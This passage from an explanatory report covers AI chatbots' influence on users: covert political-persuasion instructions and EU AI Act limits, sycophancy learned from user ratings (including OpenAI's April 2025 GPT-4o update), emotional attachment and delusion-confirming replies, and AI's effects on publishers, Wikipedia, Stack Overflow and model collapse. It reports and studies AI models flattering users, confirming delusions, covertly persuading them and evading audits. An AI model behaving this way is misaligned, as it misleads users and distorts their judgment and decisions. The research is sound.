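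An AI system's operator has the best opportunity to influence a user's political views when the user raises the subject. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for one week in September 2026. About 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. In 500 million conversations, 0.01% would be 50,000 requests. Velez and colleagues expect people who discuss politics with a chatbot to be politically engaged and hard to persuade, but that seems less likely for someone who asks how to vote on an obscure local measure. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the largest shift came in conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

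The volunteers may also differ from most users. Fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled, and the researchers had told them they might encounter persuasive information. Someone who expects persuasion may resist it better than an ordinary user would.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The ban covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour or has that effect. The technique must also impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would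 not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that an operator can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone.

The requirement of significant harm leaves many practices outside the ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples that the Commission considers unlikely to cause such harm, including companion chatbots that try to keep users engaged without manipulative or deceptive methods. The Commission's guidelines don't treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself. The guidelines are not binding, so courts may interpret the ban differently.

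The case against the agency that hides the free adviser from claimants would be fairly strong under Article 5, because the agency deceives people about a specific decision and they may lose months of income. The covert instruction about basic income is also deceptive, but a regulator would struggle to show that a 0.034 SD shift in opinion had distorted anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm. Article 5 also does not prohibit a chatbot from arguing openly for a candidate, which had far more effect in the experiments, though users can at least recognise open persuasion and end the conversation.

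Regulators would also have to find the hidden instruction. Searching for persuasive language won't work, because chatbots use it without being told to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) identified at least one persuasive technique, most often an appeal to logic, in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies in simulated everyday conversations. Velez and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watching for answers that become more political. An auditor who put 100 everyday questions to Velez and colleagues' covert assistant could expect about three mentions of basic income, and almost none from the unmodified assistant. That would be enough to raise suspicion, unless the operator recognised the auditor and switched the instruction off.

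## Flattery and emotional attachment

A chatbot can also sway people without hidden instructions, because developers train it partly on what users like. Suppose a claimant drafts an appeal that accuses the benefits officer of fraud and leaves out the pay slips that would win the case, then asks a chatbot for feedback. The chatbot could point out the missing pay slips and advise dropping the accusation, or it could call the letter powerful and urge the claimant to send it today. The second response is an example of *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

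### How ratings teach a model to flatter

Once a model can predict text, developers score the answers it writes and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. These scores are called *reward signals*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Imagine that 60 of every 100 users would give the flattering answer a thumbs-up, while 40 would give one to the accurate answer. The model starts by writing each equally often. In a simplified form of training that uses only these ratings, each round multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 60/40, or 1.5. After five rounds the odds are

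$$1.5^5 \approx 7.6 \text{ to } 1$$

so about 88% of users get flattery, including most of those who would have preferred the truth. Nobody at the company decided that claimants should send bad letters.

Other reward signals normally hold this back. Suppose expert graders score the accurate answer higher by *g*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and user ratings make up a share *w* of the total score. The flattering answer wins if

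$$0.2 \times w > g \times (1 - w)$$

where 0.2 is its lead in user approval. If *g* is 0.3, flattery wins only when ratings make up more than 60% of the score. If *g* is 0.05, it wins at anything above 20%. Personal advice probably has a small *g*, because graders can check a deadline but can't look up whether someone was right to quarrel with their sister.

People tend to prefer agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others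 to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The loop is not inevitable. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people would choose, then use its predictions as a reward signal. *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), tested one such model on 360 invented conversations that invited the AI to take over the user's judgment. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed how often the AI did so. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which seems to have offset the effect of favouring answers that users like.

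### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In the example above, this amounts to raising *w*.

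OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before the release. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried more about its changed tone and style. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it because of that response. But this trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to please people would do well on those measures.

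The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model had become more agreeable abruptly enough for people to compare it with the previous week's version. Users would have had more trouble noticing a gradual shift over ten updates.

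### What agreement does to judgment

Models were sycophantic before that update and have been since. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On average, the models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

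Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Chance decided whether they got replies that endorsed their behaviour or replies that disapproved of it. The table gives the difference that endorsement made, on seven-point scales:

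| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes, half of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving one. In the live chat, endorsement increased trust in the chatbot and made people 13% more willing to use it again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of the reply but not its influence on their judgment of the dispute.

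These experiments had no neutral condition, so the gap could come from criticism making people humbler as well as from flattery making them surer. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate test with 1,099 people that included a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic version blamed the other person no more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective, than people who had talked to the neutral one. Blame is a different measure from feeling in the right, so both results can be true. But they suggest that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found was a benefit of honest disapproval.

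Chatbots that agree with users affect their political opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o about gun control or, in a control group, about owning dogs and cats. Some of the gun-control chatbots had instructions to validate the participant's view and others to question it. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare with a newer model, GPT-5.

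Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme and more certain attitudes, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. To find out why, Rathje and colleagues had some chatbots in the third experiment supply facts and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts hardened people's attitudes, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided selection of facts would therefore leave the more important problem unsolved.

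### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

A single conversation may matter little if friends later talk the user out of a bad idea, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about topics such as careers, habits and relationships.

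By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. The researchers found no difference in intellectual humility or emotional well-being either.

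The fall in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, not one of the study's main outcomes. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery is most likely to do damage. But the study lasted only three weeks, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Many commercial assistants remember them, which may make people feel even better understood.

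### Heavy users and companion chatbots

Some people want company from a chatbot more than advice. *Companion chatbots* are products that play a friend or a romantic partner, but people also become attached to general assistants in these ways. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace this attachment to the habit of inferring a mind behind fluent, responsive language. The habit normally serves people well because such language has always come from other people. They may still infer a mind even when they know that a computer program wrote the text.

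OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known research on emotional use in 2025. Phang and colleagues used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. The two teams also analysed survey answers from over 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, as The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes. People who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names.

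The four-week study was a randomised trial, but this finding is not necessarily causal. People were randomly assigned to text or voice and to kinds of topics, but not to an amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to ChatGPT more. Only comparisons between the assigned groups can show cause and effect, and according to The New York Times, voice made no difference. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not test whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier.

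Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing attachment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user and assigned people to different versions for a month. Users enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time but showed growing signs of attachment. A month of use had no discernible benefit for users' psychological or social health.

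Sharma and colleagues found that users who were strongly attached to Claude most commonly treated it as a substitute for a therapist, and that romantic partnerships were also common. Some users gave their AI partner a name and an anniversary, and kept files to carry its "memory" from one conversation to the next. In conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on the AI, about a quarter of users seemed to have no working support from other people. Their isolation may have led them to the chatbot or resulted from using it, and a single transcript can't show which.

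### How often conversations distort beliefs

Sharma and colleagues also made the largest attempt so far to count conversations that could mislead people about their own lives. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without showing the text to researchers. They rated *reality distortion potential* as severe if the AI confirmed a delusion or presented fabricated information, which happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In the worst cases, the AI answered stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In these classifications, the AI most often validated what the user already believed and less often made things up.

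A conversation that could distort a user's beliefs may not do so, so the researchers searched for signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100. Some users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements. In another 0.018%, users acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Many had sent a message the AI had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

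About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. Users gave conversations with this potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when people regretted what they had done, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harms that users notice, but relying on ratings can reward harms that users miss.

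Sharma and colleagues consider their counts of actual harm a lower bound, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. The classifier's mistakes could make the figures too high or too low. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Small shares become large numbers when a product has hundreds of millions of users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer applied the second figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time:

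$$0.0007 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 560{,}000 \text{ people}$$

This number does not measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. Psychosis and mania were common long before chatbots, and any group of 800 million people includes many who have them. Someone in a manic episode may also write to a chatbot more often. To count the cases ChatGPT caused, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have become ill without it.

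Many of the 560,000 users in OpenAI's estimate may not be ill, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Suppose 240,000 users really showed these signs, and the software caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag 192,000 people correctly and about 400,000 incorrectly, for a total close to OpenAI's estimate. The software would also miss anyone who never mentioned their symptoms.

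Families have sued AI companies over suicides, and a court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*. Evidence from such a case might show whether a chatbot helped to start a person's delusion or encouraged one they already had, but it could not show how often either happens.

### Comfort, loneliness and choice

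Chatbot companionship can help people, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. The relief recurred daily over a week. But Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) found that new college students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student for two weeks became less lonely than those who texted a supportive chatbot.

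For some users, the alternative to a chatbot is no help. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that some people turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. A study that compares a chatbot with a good friend or a therapist will underrate the chatbot's value to these users.

Adults may also reasonably choose a bond that outsiders find sad. People become attached to fictional characters and pets, and most societies do not interfere. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that adults sometimes willingly hand authority to someone else, and that users' high ratings could reflect a real wish to defer.

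This objection is strongest when users know that a chatbot is flattering them. A person who enjoys its compliments but discounts them has made an informed choice. But participants in the political experiments considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often called a chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner and mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has not made an informed choice. The objection also doesn't extend easily to children. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a survey in which 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for personal support.

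### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials looked good. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 to encourage contact with other people and to avoid affirming delusions. In the company's automated test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, 42% fewer undesirable answers. Across the mental health reviews, clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no precise standard to train models towards.

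Companies still have a commercial incentive to make chatbots warm. A few weeks later, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational, and Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that it could encourage unhealthy attachments. Warmth is different from sycophancy, since a kind friend can still point out the missing pay slips, but the two may be hard to separate in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

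Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of roughly 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The rate also rose from 9% to 18% when users pushed back against an answer. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems in which the user applies this kind of pressure.

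Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the openings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 explained that the messages were fine but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training because so much else changes between models.

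OpenAI's figures are for a model from October 2025 and Anthropic's are for models from spring 2026, and both companies have since released newer ones. Each company also wrote its own test and graded the answers with its own software, so users can't compare Anthropic's 9% with OpenAI's 97% to judge which assistant is more honest. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits for sycophancy before release, which could produce comparable scores. These audits would have to include long conversations and users who argue back, because a model that gives the claimant sound advice in its first answer may still praise the letter by its fifth.

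## What AI use does to the sources and variety of knowledge

A chatbot that gives honest and accurate advice can still harm the websites the advice came from. Suppose a charity publishes the clearest guide to benefit appeals, and a chatbot uses it to give claimants the correct deadline. Fewer claimants then visit the guide, so fewer donate or point out mistakes. If the charity stops updating the guide, the chatbot may keep giving the old deadline after the law changes.

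In one feedback loop, AI answers reduce the supply of material for later answers. AI use could also affect knowledge through training, because developers collect some of the AI-written text that goes online and use it to train new models. People who take suggestions from similar models may also end up with similar ideas, a loss of variety known as *homogenisation*. There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to websites, but it is much less certain that any of these loops has made public knowledge worse so far.

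### Fewer clicks to the pages behind the answers

Google search sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Visits from Google Discover, a feed in Google's phone apps, fell by 21%. In the United States, search visits fell by 38%, The Nation (Thailand)'s *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) reports.

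The one-third fall probably looks steeper than the longer trend because it is measured from November 2024, the month of a US presidential election, when unusually many people look for news. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that search visits in the Chartbeat data had fallen 21% since May 2023. If both figures end in November 2025, visits in November 2024 were about 18% higher than in May 2023.

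Publishers have also made up for some of the lost visitors. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, partly because more readers came directly or moved between pages on the same site. People are getting more of their news from social media and video platforms, which now reach more people than news organisations' own sites and apps. Chartbeat's figures can't separate these changes from the effect of AI answers.

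An experiment can. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure. Overviews came up in about 42% of searches, and the extension recorded when one would have appeared even if it was hidden. The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, not counting advertisements:

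| Type of search | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38% when they appeared, and Agarwal and Sen later estimated the reduction at 39.8%. The small difference in the second row could be due to chance, as expected, because those searches had no overviews for the extension to hide. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page. Google has argued that people who click after reading an overview are more valuable visitors, but those visitors stayed no longer on the sites they opened.

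The experiment also helps to interpret weaker evidence. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The overviews themselves seem to cause most of this gap, because when Agarwal and Sen hid them, people clicked nearly as often on those searches as on searches that wouldn't have shown one. Without the experiment, the gap might only mean that Google shows overviews for questions that need no further reading.

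Applied to all the searches in the experiment, the figures in the table imply that overviews reduced clicks by about 16%:

$$1 - \frac{0.42 \times 0.38 + 0.58 \times 0.63}{0.42 \times 0.61 + 0.58 \times 0.63} \approx 0.16$$

That is about half the fall Chartbeat measured. The comparison is rough, since the experiment covered desktop searches on every subject and Chartbeat covers news sites. Overviews had also been standard in the United States for six months by November 2024, so Chartbeat's starting figure already included some of their effect. AI summaries are probably an important cause of publishers' losses, but not the only one.

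Participants who saw overviews neither found information easier to get nor rated the results more highly. This is surprising if summaries save effort, though a survey after two weeks could miss a few seconds saved on each search.

Lost clicks matter most to sites that depend on advertising or need new subscribers. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. But that period began two years before Google introduced its AI overviews. Researchers have not yet shown how much less journalism publishers produce because of AI answers.

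### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia sells no advertising, but it needs readers because some become editors. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured how Google's AI overviews affected visits to Wikipedia from search. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but had not done so in Germany or France when the study period ended that December. The researchers compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, and did the same with French.

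By the end of 2024, search visits to the English articles had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million fewer visits a month. That many visits might bring in $0.9 million to $3.1 million on a site with advertising. The effect on people who saw an overview was probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. A comparison with the Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan trust this figure less because the audiences differ more, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of language.

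AI only partly explains the pattern of the longer decline in Wikipedia views. In *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, Villa (2026) sampled 5,000 important articles in eight languages and found 26% fewer views in the year to March 2026 than in 2016–19. Views of mathematics, physical science and technology articles fell by 43% to 85%, while biographies and geography held up much better. This would make sense if people now ask chatbots to explain technical subjects. But English lost the fewest readers, even though chatbots are widely used and work best in English. Villa also lists social media, apps and changes in Google's rankings as possible causes.

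Wikipedia is also attracting fewer new editors. According to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, monthly registrations fell from 317,000 in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%, so a smaller group is doing more of the work. The registration figures don't show how much of the drop came after ChatGPT's release. The article attributes the loss of readers mainly to a generation that scrolls instead of searching, and says AI sped up the loss but didn't cause it.

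*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) looked for a more direct effect by comparing articles that resemble ChatGPT's answers with articles that don't. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary, views fell more for the similar articles, and there was weaker evidence that people edited them less. Wikipedia has clearly lost readers to AI answers, but there is only weak evidence that it has lost contributors to them.

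### Questions that programmers no longer ask in public

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has lost nearly all its new contributions. PPC Land gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

In July 2026 the site received 1,442 questions, about as many as it got every five hours at its peak in March 2014.

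Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* warns against attributing the whole decline to AI, because it began years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the site's moderators went on strike in 2023. Many newcomers had also found the site unfriendly. But these factors don't explain most of the fall. Between 2020 and 2022, questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, the site would have received about 817,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number.

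The first questions people stopped asking were the easy ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Questions about common topics, on which models had plenty of training text, also declined relative to questions about rare ones.

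Han and colleagues conclude that complex, less common knowledge persists, but the amount of it can fall even as its share grows, because the total is shrinking. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025. Research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that in the first months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while the number that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

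When beginners take common questions to a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, they get faster answers, and little is lost because the site already has many versions of those questions. More is lost when a programmer solves a problem involving new software in a private chat, because nobody else can find the solution and other AI developers can't train their models on it. Stack Overflow's archive of about 24 million questions is still available, but it will become increasingly out of date.

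This need not happen everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

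The study also shows that an existing trend can look like an effect of AI. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18%. But when Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found that these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. Six months was early in ChatGPT's spread, but advice posts were also higher in 2024–25. By then Google had begun to license Reddit's content and use it in AI Overviews, which may have brought Reddit more visitors.

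### How much online text AI writes

AI now writes a substantial share of new web pages, though estimates differ widely by type of page. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language articles through an AI detector, which classed about half of the newest as mostly AI-written. Graphite found that this share had stopped growing in 2024. Many of the AI-written articles are seen by few people, since articles by humans still dominated Google's results. Some publishers block the web archive that Graphite sampled, so the sample may under-represent human writing.

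The share is lower where editors select the text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of US news articles were at least partly written by AI. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimates that more than 5% of new English articles in August 2024 contained substantial AI text. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the share among new Wikipedia articles as growing.

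All these figures depend on detectors, which measure how predictable a text's wording is or look for other statistical traces. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 new articles, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 40 AI articles and 19 human ones, which gives an estimate of 5.9%. That is close to the true 5%, but people wrote about a third of the flagged articles. If writers then edit the AI text so that the detector catches only 40% of it, the estimate falls to 3.9%, even though AI's true share is still 5%.

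AI text is harder to detect when it is short or comes from a newer model. Ibrahim and Zaki tested two detectors on text by four models. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On Reddit posts, the detector Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.97 for text by GPT-4o and 0.88 for text by GLM-5.2, a model from 2026. On comments, which are shorter, its scores fell to 0.79 and 0.55. The second detector did better on comments but still scored only 0.70 for GLM-5.2.

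Ibrahim and Zaki compared average detector scores before and after ChatGPT instead of judging single posts. This cancels out a detector's constant errors. The share of AI-written posts rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. That is too little to explain why the number of advice posts held up, although a rise at the upper end of the uncertainty range could explain more of it. Neither detector showed an extra rise in AI-written comments, but a detector that can barely recognise text from newer models would probably miss one.

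### What happens when models train on AI text

*Model collapse* is a loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. To illustrate the process, a bell curve (a normal distribution) can serve as a simple model. Someone fits the curve to data by calculating the data's mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They draw 100 random values from the curve, discard the original data, and fit a new curve to those values. Then they repeat the process with the new curve.

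The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each fitted curve is a little too narrow on average. With 100 values, the expected variance shrinks by one part in 100 each time:

$$E[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = 0.99\,\sigma^2_t \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of the original. A typical run ends at about 13%, but a few runs that keep much more variance raise the average. Rare values disappear fastest. Values at least three original standard deviations from the mean first turn up about once in 370 draws. With 37% of the variance and the same mean, they would turn up about once in 1.4 million. For a language model, the equivalents of rare values are unusual words, minority dialects and little-known facts.

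Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), in *Nature*. They trained a language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on text generated by the first, and continued for several generations. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models had 125 million parameters, tiny even then, and the harshest version of the experiment discarded all the original text, but news reports often treated the result as a forecast for commercial AI.

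Keeping the original data prevents this kind of collapse. If each new curve in the bell-curve example is fitted to the 100 original values as well as 100 new ones, the expected variance levels off at about 99.7% of its starting value. Drawing just 10 of every 100 values fresh from the original source would hold it at about 95%. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original text.

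Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this more fully in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Errors kept growing when each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, but when AI data accumulated alongside the original data, errors stayed below a fixed limit, both in a mathematical model and in experiments with text, images and molecules. Accumulation is closer to what happens in practice, since old web pages mostly stay up and developers hold archives from before 2022.

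Models were still improving in 2026, more than three years after AI text began spreading across the web, so the prediction that this text would soon ruin new models has failed. Developers now deliberately train models on AI-written text, which they can filter for quality, and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. A checked answer adds new information even if a model wrote it.

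A slower loss of variety is harder to rule out, because benchmarks mostly test whether an answer is correct, and a model could get better at that while its range of styles and viewpoints narrows. Original data also protects only knowledge that existed when someone collected it. Pages from 2021 don't include a 2026 change to a benefit rule, so models' knowledge of recent subjects depends on people continuing to publish.

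### When many people take similar suggestions

AI suggestions can improve each person's work while making the work of a group more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote without AI, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Judges rated stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. Less creative writers gained the most. But stories by writers who could get one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than stories written without AI.

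The models cause part of the loss of variety because they return to the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than one would expect.

Training a model to please its users may also make its writing less varied. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He found that essays written with a model trained on human feedback were less varied, while a model without that training had no significant effect. The loss came from the text the model contributed, and the text people typed themselves was as varied as before.

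People's ideas may remain more alike after they stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 61 students do creative tasks over a week. Students who used ChatGPT performed better while they had it and returned to their starting level without it, but their ideas were still more alike 30 days later. The sample was small, and the result needs repeating.

AI can also add variety, depending on what people would otherwise see. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze and colleagues had more than 800 people read earlier ideas for a creative task before writing their own. Those who saw many AI-written ideas produced a more varied set than those who saw only human ones, but their individual ideas were no better. The researchers mixed AI ideas into a shared list, whereas each writer in the story experiment consulted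 the same model separately.

The cost of similarity depends on the task. A thousand claimants whose appeal letters share a clear structure lose nothing, and officials can read them faster. Variety matters when a group is searching for something that works. Suppose ten charities each try a different way to reach claimants who miss their deadlines, and each way has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

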